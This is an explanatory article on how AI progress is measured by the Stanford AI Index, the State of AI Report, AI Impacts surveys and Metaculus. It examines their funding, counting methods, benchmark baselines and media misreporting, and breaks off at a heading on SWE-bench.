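# How AI progress is tracked: the Stanford AI Index, industry reports, AI Impacts surveys and Metaculus forecasts

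## What the main sources are and what kind of evidence each gives

Journalists, officials and researchers rely on a handful of unofficial trackers to follow how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing, because no statistics office publishes a single figure for it as one does for inflation. Four of these trackers come up often. The AI Index is a yearly data report from Stanford University. The State of AI Report is a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys AI researchers. Metaculus is a website where thousands of people forecast future events. These sources collect different kinds of evidence, so their answers to the same question can differ even when none contains an error.

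Take the question of how close AI is to doing most human work.

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), provides measurements of what AI can do now and how widely it is used. AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps, completed about 66% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test made of real computer work. Robots succeeded 89.4% of the time on RLBench, a test in software simulation, but at only 12% of household tasks. About 88% of organizations have adopted AI, but the share deploying agents is in single digits in nearly every business function.

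Benaich (2026) writes *State of AI Report 2026* as an investor in the industry. He cites the AI company Anthropic's figure that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's measured model research in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with people still setting the tasks. He adds that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement, but predicts that within a year an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research given equal time and computing power.

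AI Impacts surveys researchers directly. Its latest results, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, give two dates, 2042 and 2098, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. The first is the year by which the combined answers reach a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), AI Impacts' term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is the 50% year for "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which full automation of every occupation becomes possible. The dates are 56 years apart, although the two events sound nearly the same. According to Portfolio, the survey team does not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. Both dates concern when automation becomes feasible, not when people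 will lose their jobs. The definition of HLMI in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

Metaculus asks its users when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. It combines their answers into one date, which shifts as forecasters change their minds, so two articles published a month apart can both quote Metaculus correctly and give different dates. The AI Impacts dates are for a different event, machines being able to do all work, so they could differ from the Metaculus date even if everyone involved held the same views.

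### Who makes them and who pays

The AI Index began as an idea within the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running Stanford project, and its ninth annual edition came out in April 2026. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International chair the Index. Most of the steering committee are academics, but it also includes Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google. Much of the work is compiling data from other organizations, including McKinsey, LinkedIn, the code-hosting site GitHub and Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. Stanford HAI calls the Index independent and notes that organizations with a stake in the technology produce much of the field's data. Some of the Index's own suppliers have such a stake. The front matter lists "supporting partners" but not what any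 of them pays.

Benaich edits the State of AI Report, a free report that has come out every year since 2018. He produces it with Air Street Capital, a venture firm that invests in AI companies. For the 2026 edition, the firm advertised a fee of up to $3,000 for about 30 days of research, including fact-checking and coordinating peer review. The State of AI website describes the report as independent, in contrast to vendor-sponsored ones, but it is independent only in a narrow sense because Benaich owns stakes in companies he writes about. In the 2026 edition, he lists Wayve and Odyssey among his robotics-related investments and then describes new systems from both. A year earlier, he acknowledged conflicts of interest without specifying them, according to *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a summary of the 2025 edition. Disclosure helps, but an investor still chooses which evidence about robots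 the reader sees.

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to *AI Impacts (Organisation)*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum. Grace has led all four of its researcher surveys, which ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Publication can be very slow. Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026.

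In an appeal for donations from around 2023, AI Impacts said it was supported by private donors, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about advanced AI. The EA Forum entry puts support up to July 2022 at over $450,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $180,000 from Open Philanthropy. The second figure looks too low, because Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* records a single grant of $364,893 in June 2022. Open Philanthropy files that grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and the surveys ask about these risks, so critics have wondered whether the results lean toward the funders' beliefs. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that money for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and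 that much of what she raises for the survey goes to paying respondents around $50 each so that people without strong views on AI risk also reply. This is a decent answer to the charge of slanted results, but a weaker one to the milder worry that funders influence which questions anybody asks.

Metaculus is the only one of the four that runs continuously instead of publishing editions. The astrophysicist Anthony Aguirre, the cosmologist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded it in November 2015, according to the EA Forum. In her letter *Metaculus year in review 2022*, chief executive Dempsey reported a core grant of $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy and the site's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to stated public aims. Metaculus also hires out its professional forecasters and sets up private forecasting spaces for organizations.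 Open Philanthropy has therefore funded both the survey group and the forecasting site, but the two recruit respondents quite differently, so agreement between their answers still counts as some evidence.

### Counts, test scores, reports of use and forecasts

Almost every figure in these sources is a count, a test score, someone's account of what they currently do, or a forecast. The AI Index consists mostly of the first three, AI Impacts and Metaculus are known for forecasts, and Benaich's State of AI Report mixes all four, sometimes on the same page.

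A count is a tally of things that exist or have happened, such as models released, patents granted or dollars invested. The hard part is usually deciding what to include and then finding it. The AI Index's count of "notable" models, for example, covers the models that Epoch AI's researchers judge important enough to enter in their database, so the total depends on their judgment as well as on what companies release. A count's definition can also exclude relevant activity. Stanford HAI warns that figures for private investment probably understate China's spending on AI, because the Chinese state invests through government guidance funds. A rise in documented AI incidents could mean that more incidents happened or that more people recorded them.

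Test scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as OSWorld, used to score AI systems. To interpret a score, a benchmark's users often compare it with a human baseline, the score of a chosen group of people on the same tasks. If the people solve 80 tasks out of 100 and a system solves 76, the system has reached 95% of the human baseline but still fails about one task in four. Against a stronger group that solves 95, the same system would reach only 80% of the baseline.

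Scores can mislead in several ways. A model's training data may have included the test questions. The developer may have run the test itself, and Stanford HAI notes that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report. The software around the model also affects the score. Benaich cites a controlled study in which better tools, context and feedback raised one model's success on coding tasks by 13 percentage points with no change to the model. Even a sound score may be a poor guide to performance outside the test. The robots are the clearest example, because their results in simulation did not predict how well they would do housework.

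The 88% for organizations is a third kind of statement, a respondent's report of present use. The adoption rate depends on what the survey counted as use. Under a loose definition, a company where one team drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a company that has rebuilt its call center around AI, so near-universal adoption and single-digit deployment of agents can both be true. Respondents may also not know what their colleagues do, or may want to sound modern. Results also depend on who answers. *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) introduced a survey of AI practitioners, and Dubach (2025), in a personal blog post titled *The State of AI Report 2025*, objected that an open survey of some 1,200 such people gives a heavily skewed picture of professionals in general.

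Forecasts differ from the other sources because nobody can check them until the date arrives. The usual summary is a median forecast, the middle value of a set. If five forecasters name 2030, 2035, 2042, 2070 and 2200, the median is 2042, and it would still be 2042 if the last of them had said "never". People also use the term for the date by which a single forecast gives a 50% chance. AI Impacts' 2042 is a median in this second sense, taken from a blend of all the respondents' probability curves. Half of the probability in that blend lies after 2042, and some of it may lie centuries after, so "researchers expect human-level AI in 2042" is a poor paraphrase.

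Forecasts can be wrong because the future is hard to predict, and expertise in building AI may not help much with predicting when advances will happen. Grace acknowledges this and advises readers to treat her respondents' answers as rough estimates. Surveys also add errors of their own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods in this field, notes that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their own field, and that different wordings of a question produce substantially different answers. The 56-year gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labor is the obvious example of the effect of wording.

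A forecasting site has to word its questions more strictly than a survey does, because it must eventually decide who was right. It does this using resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question. People could disagree about whether AI had replaced translators by 2030, so a site might instead ask, "Will the US Bureau of Labor Statistics report fewer than 20,000 employed translators for 2030?" That question can be settled, although the answer could be yes for reasons unrelated to AI. Resolution criteria often make a question answerable in this way while changing it somewhat from what the reader wanted to know. Vaguer predictions leave more room for judgment when they are graded. Benaich, who grades his own, scored last year's prediction about opposition to US data centers as a partial hit, because the backlash had arrived but its effect on the November elections was still unknown.

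Metaculus has thousands of settled questions, enough to check its forecasts' calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If forecasts are well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. But someone who says 50% before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated without providing any useful information, so Metaculus also scores forecasts with formulas that reward confident forecasts that turn out to be right. The long-range dates in AI Impacts' surveys can't be checked for decades, if ever, and a good record on short-range questions is only partial evidence of accuracy on long-range ones. Three Metaculus staff members who defended the site's results on AI conceded that doing well across many questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one, such as the date of general AI.

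### In the news and in government

The press treats the AI Impacts surveys as the standard guide to what AI researchers think. TIME's *Katja Grace*, a short profile, credits her with giving the public "some sense" of their views. In January 2024, after the third survey's results appeared, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* noted that the coverage kept repeating one claim, a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* attributed the figure to "the leading AI scientists". The figure was the median opinion on a question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but the coverage presented it as a measured risk. The respondents had published at any of six AI conferences and journals, which makes them a much wider group than the field's leaders. One paragraph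 below the claim, Gizmodo did quote the authors' warning that such predictions are not a "reliable guide to objective truth".

Portfolio handled the fourth survey with more care in October 2026. It gave the 10% response rate and noted that the question covers more than extinction and that the answers were over 18 months old at publication. It also repeated the survey's caveat that the sample probably underweights researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

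Policymakers mostly encounter forecasts second-hand, in reviews of evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers the chance that AI progress will speed up enough to fit six years' worth into two. It draws on a pilot study from outside the four sources, in which the median AI forecasting expert put the chance at 20% and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, put it at 8%. The report presents both numbers as evidence that informed people disagree, which is more defensible than picking one, and describes the planning problem this disagreement creates for governments.

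In 2022, Metaculus staff also wrote a paper with the Virginia Department of Health and the University of Virginia on forecasting the Omicron wave of COVID-19 by combining the site's predictions with computer models. Case counts arrived within weeks, so health officials could check the forecasts' accuracy during the epidemic. The same year, Metaculus and a partner embedded its forecasts in more than 800 news articles. Many of those forecasts were on questions that would take far longer to settle.

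## Counts in the Stanford AI Index: models, papers, patents, money and incidents

Stanford HAI's researchers produce some of the AI Index's counts by searching public databases of papers and patents. For many of the others, they rely on seven outside suppliers, including the job-market firm Lightcast, the data firm Quid, and Zeki, which tracks AI specialists. Each supplier has its own rules about what to include, and Stanford HAI prints many of these rules in an appendix to the 2026 edition. The rules often determine whether a figure can be used to compare countries or years.

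### Notable models

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the Index, lists 95 notable AI models released in 2025, including 50 from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. According to the chapter, Epoch AI's researchers select the models by hand, using criteria that include advances on the state of the art, historical significance and high citation rates. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. Curators can easily miss a model that a company uses only internally or one that attracts little attention outside its own country. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a joint US-Chinese model can count twice.

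The totals also change after publication because Epoch AI keeps adding models, including old ones, so readers who compare editions can get even the direction of change wrong. Stanford HAI reports that releases fell in every major region from 2024 to 2025. But Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a commentary on the Index, gives 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024, and the new figures for 2025 are 50 and 30. A reader comparing them would conclude that US output grew by a quarter and China's doubled. These figures are consistent with the reported fall only if later additions to the database have raised the 2024 counts above 50 and 30.

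The reported fall may also be partly an artifact of when the data was collected. Stanford HAI copied the database on 12 February 2026, when Epoch AI's researchers had spent only six weeks looking for the last models of 2025 but more than a year looking for those of 2024. The count for the latest year is therefore probably too low, so it is safest to compare years within a single edition and treat the final year as provisional.

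Outside the two leading countries, the numbers are small. South Korea had five notable models in 2025, four of them from LG AI Research, so one laboratory's release schedule could change the country's rank from year to year. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. The consulting firm BCG nevertheless cites South Korea's top-five place in its own study of which countries are ready for AI, according to Business Today's *AI race beyond US, China*.

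Another weakness of the count is that companies now disclose much less about the models in it. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing parameter counts (the number of adjustable values in a model, a rough measure of its size) for several of their largest systems. Reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI thinks this understates growth because the models most likely to be larger are missing from the data.

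Epoch AI can still estimate training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Its researchers work from the hardware and how long it ran, or from the model's design and the amount of training data. If neither method is possible, they may infer compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know. Estimates made this way can't serve as evidence that more compute produces better scores, because they already assume that it does. Stanford HAI acknowledges that nobody can fully substantiate the recent comparison of US and Chinese training compute. Commentators at Fudan University argue that outsiders can no longer get basic facts about the most advanced models, and that this threatens any regulation that depends on measuring them. They point out that the Index's list of top takeaways omits this trend.

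### Papers and patents

To count AI papers, the Index's researchers start with the publications that OpenAlex, an open database of more than 260 million research publications, classes as computer science. They then run the titles and abstracts through software called the CSO Classifier, which uses a large catalog of computer science topics, including 2,369 AI topics. The software finds direct mentions of the catalog's topics and uses word embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) to find related concepts. It then merges the two sets of results, removes irrelevant topics and adds broader categories.

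A radiology paper that uses AI may never reach the classifier, because the search begins with computer science. For its science chapter, Stanford HAI searches a different database, Web of Science, for natural science articles containing phrases such as "machine learning" and "neural network". The report therefore has two definitions of an AI paper, and their totals shouldn't be added or compared. The appendix describes machine translation of patents but mentions none for papers, so papers without an English abstract could also be missed.

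Comparisons over time also need care. The latest version of the topic catalog added more than 150 AI topics, which can raise the count even if no one writes more papers. The researchers date each paper by its most recent version, so a paper that appeared online in 2023 and in a journal in 2024 counts toward 2024. Each country with an author on a paper gets one full count. If researchers from the United States, China and Britain write a paper together, the three national totals rise by three while the world total rises by one. This inflates the totals of countries whose researchers often collaborate with colleagues abroad.

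The Index also ranks countries by how many of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers they produced. According to Fudan University, China's number rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, the last year in the series, while the US number fell from 64 to 46. For this ranking, the researchers assign an organization to the country of its headquarters, so a paper from an American company's London laboratory counts as American.

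The patent count begins with PATSTAT, a database from the European Patent Office. The researchers machine-translate foreign titles and abstracts, search them for AI terms, and add patents with AI-related classification codes. They group filings for the same invention into a family to avoid counting it more than once.

The AI Index counts only granted patents, from 2010 onward. Patent offices often take years to decide, so the figures lag well behind the inventions. Stanford HAI assigns each invention to the authority that published its earliest recorded grant, which may not be where the inventors work. If a German company wins its first grant for an invention from the US patent office, the invention counts as American. China's lead in AI patent grants therefore means that more inventions received their first grant there than anywhere else. The Index also reports that the United States has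 higher-impact patents, so the number of grants is a poor guide to which country has the more important inventions.

### Private investment

Quid supplies the investment figures. Its analysts search more than 8 million company profiles for the words "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning", and keep companies that have received over $1.5 million in the past ten years. Quid takes the funding data from the financial database Capital IQ and fills gaps with another database, Crunchbase.

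This method selects companies, not projects. If a drug developer that describes itself as an AI company raises money for an ordinary chemistry laboratory, the whole sum presumably counts as AI investment. Fashionable labels therefore raise the total, while deals with undisclosed amounts lower it. Private investment also excludes the money that Google and other large firms spend on their own data centers, which Stanford HAI reports separately as capital expenditure. A few deals account for much of the total. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in March 2025 makes up 14% of the US total if Quid counted it in full for that year.

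That US total was $285.9 billion in 2025, about 23 times China's $12.4 billion. Stanford HAI warns that the comparison leaves out China's guidance funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Fudan University puts the funds' total investment across all industries at about $912 billion.

The $184 billion covers 24 years and China's $12.4 billion covers only 2025, so the two can't be added directly. Spread evenly, the guidance money comes to about $7.7 billion a year. Adding that to the 2025 figure gives $20.1 billion and reduces the US lead to about 14 to 1. If the funds had invested all of it in the last ten years of the period, the yearly amount would be $18.4 billion and the ratio about 9 to 1.

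Neither result is an estimate for 2025, because the guidance-fund figure stops in 2023 and China has since announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other technologies. Quid's data also include minority stakes held by governments, so some guidance-fund deals may already be counted in the $12.4 billion. A full comparison would also include American companies' spending on their own data centers, which would widen the gap again. The United States almost certainly leads by a wide margin, but the 23-to-1 ratio describes private deals and doesn't measure the two countries' total effort.

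Fudan's commentators think the omission comes from a difference in statistical scope, which reflects different economic systems. They say American venture capital and cloud companies concentrate money in a few leading laboratories, while Chinese industrial policy spreads it across applications and manufacturing. This seems plausible, but two national totals can't show where the money went within each economy.

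### Talent and skills

LinkedIn counts a member as AI talent if the person lists at least two AI engineering skills or has held an AI job. By this measure, AI talent makes up 0.88% of LinkedIn's US members. People write their own profiles, so the figure depends on what they choose to list as well as what they can do, and on who uses LinkedIn. The 48 countries and territories in the data include neither mainland China nor Japan, and South Africa is the only one in sub-Saharan Africa.

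In the appendix, LinkedIn's AI skills diffusion index for the United States is 1,075 times higher than in March 2023. LinkedIn takes the share of members who list at least one AI skill, adjusts it for the variety of skills they list, and divides by the value in an early baseline period, so a very small baseline can produce a very large multiple. Leaving the adjustment aside, the starting share must have been below one in a thousand, because 1,075 times that would be more than all of LinkedIn's members. If it was 10 in a million, for example, the share would now be 10,750 in a million, or about 1%.

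LinkedIn advises reading the index as a measure of how fast the skills are growing, not how common they are. Its own example is hard to follow because it introduces an index for AI engineering, the ability to build AI systems, but then gives the increase for AI literacy, the ability to use and judge them. Stanford HAI names the United Arab Emirates, Chile and South Africa as the places where AI engineering skills are growing fastest, but fast growth from a low base doesn't put a country ahead of those where such skills were already common.

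Lightcast measures demand for AI workers from online job advertisements. An advertisement counts as an AI job if it mentions any one of more than 300 skills. These include "servomotor", "screen reader" and "interactive kiosk", so an advertisement for someone to repair kiosks could count. The measured level of demand is therefore probably too high. The trend could still be informative if the list stayed the same, but Lightcast added 24 skills and a new group for AI agents for the 2026 edition. A consistent series therefore requires taking the figures for earlier years from the new edition.

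Zeki tracks a narrower group, 658,000 people with a record of contributing to AI research, data collections or models. Its data cover 21 countries, not including China. This weakens the Index's claim that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, because Zeki is the only supplier of talent data that the appendix lists for that chapter.

The same chapter reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and fell 80% in the last year alone. If 100 people moved in 2017, those percentages imply that about 55 moved in the second-to-last year and 11 in the last, so roughly half of the decline happened in the last year.

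Some of that drop could come from the method. People often update their online profiles late, and when Zeki has no recent information about someone, it assumes they haven't moved. Zeki smooths its trends over 12 months to allow for delays, but smoothing can't add moves that nobody has recorded yet. The true number of recent arrivals is probably higher than reported. The decline may still be real and large, but the final year is the least reliable part of the series.

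### Incidents

The publicly searchable AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. It covers cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Human editors review submissions, which draw on journalism and other sources, and check that AI was sufficiently involved. This review improves the records but slows additions. Stanford HAI acknowledges that coverage leans toward English-language media and prominent cases, so the count of harmful events is surely too low, especially outside the English-speaking world.

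The 55% increase could reflect more harm, more complete reporting, or both. Suppose 1,000 events in 2024 met the database's definition and its editors recorded 233 of them. A count of 362 the next year could mean that there were another 1,000 events and the editors caught 36% instead of 23%, or that there were about 1,550 events and they caught the same share as before. If people also used AI twice as much in 2025, even 1,550 events would mean fewer events per use. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* similarly notes that more cases enter the records as companies deploy more AI. The total also counts a near miss the same as a death.

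The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a second tracker, which collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. It found 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Stanford HAI notes that both trackers show a sharp rise. This makes it less likely that the rise comes from a quirk of one database. But both trackers depend heavily on the news, so more press coverage of AI would raise both counts even if harm stayed level. The Index keeps the smaller AI Incident Database as its main source because that database's records are more stable, although the database's editors still add incidents to past years.

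### The Global AI Vibrancy Tool

Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* also combines many of these counts into a ranking of 36 countries. It uses 42 indicators, grouped into eight "pillars" such as research, the economy, education, public opinion and infrastructure. A panel of experts sets the weight of each pillar in a country's overall score, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). The indicators include journal publications, private investment and the number of AI laws passed, so the ranking has the same problems as the counts it uses. It also depends on opinions about what makes a country strong in AI, since some people would see a large number of AI laws as a handicap.

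An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Three countries have scores out of 100 in research, the economy and public opinion. The last three columns give their totals under different sets of weights, each listed in that order.

| Country | Research | Economy | Public opinion | Weights 40/50/10 | Weights 50/30/20 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 90 | 30 | 72 | 63 | 60 |
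| B | 90 | 50 | 50 | 66 | 70 | 63.3 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 95 | 49.5 | 56 | 61.7 |

Under the first set of weights, Country A scores 0.4 × 60 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 72 and ranks first. It ranks second with less weight on the economy and last with equal weights, although nothing in the country has changed. Crouse notes in *Stanford Report* that users of the real tool can set their own weights. Trying several sets is a good test of whether a country's rank is meaningful.

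Users can also choose between absolute and per-person figures, and this choice alone can change how countries rank. *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), the paper on the tool's method, puts the United States first for 2023, followed by China and the United Kingdom, but finds that smaller countries such as Singapore do better per person.

In the 2026 edition of the Index, Stanford HAI promised to update the Global AI Vibrancy Tool by the end of the year. There was no sign of the update by early December 2026, so the latest version is the one described in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*, dated 24 November 2025. In that version the United States scored 78.60, China 36.95 and India 21.59, according to a brief news item from Aigazine, *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete*. India had come fourth, behind the United Kingdom, in the earlier ranking announced in Stanford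 HAI's *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking*. But the 2025 version changed some data sources and metrics, so India's rise doesn't necessarily mean that it gained on the United Kingdom.

Other organizations make similar measurements and get different results. China's Institute of Scientific and Technical Information scores 46 countries and gives the United States 78.44 points and China 60.49, according to *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper. The American score is almost identical to Stanford's, but China trails by 18 points instead of nearly 42. The institute has found that this gap has shrunk each year since 2023. Its 41 indicators include activity in open-source projects and patents per person. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and a Chinese institute may prefer measures that favor China, just as an American university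 may overlook some of them.

The Swiss business school IMD ranks countries on digital and AI competitiveness together. Its November 2026 list, as reported in VietnamPlus' *Top 10 nước dẫn đầu thế giới về năng lực cạnh tranh*, puts Singapore, the Netherlands and Denmark directly behind the United States, with China seventh. Of its 88 criteria, 37 come from a survey of executives. The United States leads all three rankings despite their different weights, while China's place depends on what the compilers measure.

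### Oversight and independence

The steering committee has 18 members, counting the chairs, and five of them list a company among their affiliations: Jack Clark (Anthropic), James Manyika (Google), Terah Lyons (JPMorgan Chase), Juan Carlos Niebles (Salesforce) and Yoav Shoham (AI21 Labs). Niebles and Shoham also hold Stanford posts. Fudan University's commentary says OpenAI is represented on the committee too, but no member of the 2026 committee lists it as an affiliation.

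Besides advising, Manyika contributed to the chapters on the economy and science, and Shoham to those on research and technical performance, according to Stanford HAI. Clark is in the report's list of authors but is not credited with any chapter. Staff of the data suppliers also contributed to chapters that use their data. McKinsey employees, for example, contributed to the economy chapter, which relies on McKinsey's survey for its figures on how many firms use AI.

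Stanford HAI bases its claim that the Index is independent partly on openness. Anyone can download the public data and charts, the appendix explains many of the methods, and the report lists some of its gaps, including those in its coverage of Chinese investment and AI incidents. The report also includes findings unfavorable to AI companies, such as a fall from 58 to 40 in a year in their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a separate rating of how much developers disclose.

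The AI Index depends on the industry for data. Stanford HAI states that it assumes the benchmark scores companies report are accurate, and where companies disclose nothing, its researchers can only estimate or leave a gap. This dependence is a more practical concern than committee members altering figures to suit their employers, and the report contains no evidence that they have.

The AI Index also contains ordinary mistakes. In its list of top takeaways, Stanford HAI compares the water used in a year to run OpenAI's model GPT-4o with the drinking needs of 1.2 million people. In the separate file for the research chapter, the figure is 12 million.

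## How the Stanford AI Index reports model performance

The benchmark scores in the AI Index come from tests that other organizations ran. For the technical performance chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), researchers gathered results from leaderboards, public repositories, and companies' papers, blog posts and product announcements. They assumed that companies' self-reported results were accurate.

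Independent groups supplied several of the main results. Epoch AI provided those for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the testing firm Vals.ai provided those for MMMU, a set of college-level questions with diagrams, tables and other images. The origin of other figures is less clear. The chapter's timeline of major releases lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2% or higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but a later bar chart in the same chapter lists it at 71.4%.

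Both figures may be accurate. The bar chart includes only results from one test setup, in which every model uses the same software. The higher figure presumably comes from Anthropic, which was free to build better tools around its model. The programmer Simon Willison points out on his blog that the common setup also gives every model the same instructions, so it allows a fair comparison of models but doesn't measure the quality of the tools companies build for them. Someone who compares Anthropic's 77.2% with a rival's score from the common setup is comparing tools as well as models.

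Independent leaderboards also have gaps, because a model appears only if somebody tests it. Stanford HAI reports that no model had reached the human baseline of 74.4% on Video-MMMU, a benchmark that tests learning from educational videos. But the newest OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in its chart are GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. The chart doesn't show whether those companies' later models had passed the baseline.

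### Scores as a percentage of a human baseline

The chapter opens with a chart that puts 11 benchmarks on one scale. For each benchmark and year, the researchers divide the best score that any model achieved by the human baseline:

scaled score = 100 × (best model score of the year ÷ human baseline)

This makes it possible to plot very different tests on one chart, but the people whose scores set the human baselines differ greatly from one test to another. The table applies the formula to four benchmarks, using the model and human scores that Stanford HAI prints in the chapter. Besides GPQA Diamond and MMMU, it includes LongBench v2, which tests understanding of very long documents, and ClockBench, which tests whether a model can read an analog clock. The last column gives the scaled score that a perfect model would receive.

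| Benchmark | People who set the human score | Human score | Best model score | Scaled score | Scaled score of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Expert validators | 81.2% | 93.0% | 115% | 123% |
| MMMU | The best human expert | 88.6% | 88.2% | Just under 100% | 113% |
| LongBench v2 | Experts with a 15-minute limit | 53.7% | 57.7% | 107% | 186% |
| ClockBench | People reading clocks | 90.1% | 50.6% | 56% | 111% |

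On LongBench v2, the best model beats the experts but still gets 42% of its answers wrong. The experts had only 15 minutes to work with a very long text. With an hour, they would probably have scored higher, which would have lowered the model's scaled score without any change in the model.

The MMMU chart compares models with the single best human expert, which is a much tougher comparison. Stanford HAI says in its top takeaways that models now meet or exceed the human baseline on multimodal reasoning, the skill MMMU tests, but the chapter's MMMU chart puts the leading model 0.4 points below the best expert. The two statements agree only if Stanford HAI used a lower human score for the takeaway or treated 0.4 points as a tie.

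The slopes of the lines in the 11-benchmark chart aren't comparable either. A gain of 10 percentage points would raise the scaled score by 19 points on LongBench v2 but by only 11 on ClockBench, because the human score is lower on LongBench v2.

The chart also combines the top scores of different models. In early 2026, a Gemini model led on MMMU and a Claude model led on SWE-bench Verified under the common setup, so a company that buys one of them doesn't get the best score on every line.

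### SWE-bench Verified and its missing baseline

The most widely repeated of these scaled scores is for SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a change to the code. Automated tests, which the model can't see, check whether the change solves the problem without breaking anything else.

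In its first takeaway, Stanford HAI reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose in one year from 60% to near 100% "of meeting the human baseline". But in the chapter's section on coding, the best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, solves 76.8% of the problems under the common setup as of February 2026. Both figures can be correct if the human baseline is well below 100%, but Stanford HAI gives no baseline for this benchmark in the note to the 11-benchmark chart, the passage on the benchmark or the appendix.

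Readers can roughly estimate the baseline from the other numbers. If "near 100%" means at least 95%, a best score of 76.8% implies a baseline of 77% to 81%. OpenAI gives the best score in February 2026 as 80.9%, which implies a baseline of 81% to 85%. With a baseline between 77% and 85%, the 60% for 2024 corresponds to solving about 46% to 51% of the problems. That is plausible, since *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that leading models solved 40% to 52% in early 2025. The baseline was therefore probably around 80%, but the AI Index should state it.

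It is also unclear whose performance a baseline of 80% would represent. The programmers who originally fixed the bugs would score 100%, because their fixes pass the benchmark's tests. If their score were the human baseline, the best model of early 2026 would be at about 81% of it.

METR got a different baseline by asking people to judge the code. It recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 fixes written by five AI models and 47 of the original human fixes, without being told which were which. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had already accepted all of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or with their projects' earlier decisions.

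The researchers then used this 68% as their human baseline. If maintainers approve 34% of a model's fixes, for example, the model's scaled score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. On this scale, the models' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their scores on the automated tests. Without the scaling, the gap was 35 points, so the scaling reduced it by almost a third.

About half of the AI fixes that passed the automated tests would not have been accepted. Some didn't properly solve the problem or broke other code, while others were badly written or ignored the project's standards. But the models were at a disadvantage because each had only one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer, as a human programmer usually can. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems. The results are good evidence that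 passing the tests is easier than writing code good enough to be accepted, but they don't establish how far current models fall short of that.

Many readers never saw the words "human baseline". Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the web page that presents the report, says only that performance rose "from 60% to near 100% in a single year". The Decoder, an AI news site, also reported a jump from 60 to nearly 100 percent, and OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*, a trade press brief, repeated the web page's sentence word for word. Anyone reading these versions would conclude that AI now solves almost every problem in the benchmark, although the best model in Stanford's bar chart failed nearly one in four. The journalists could have checked the full report, but Stanford itself had published the shortened claim on its website.

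### OpenAI's audit of the benchmark

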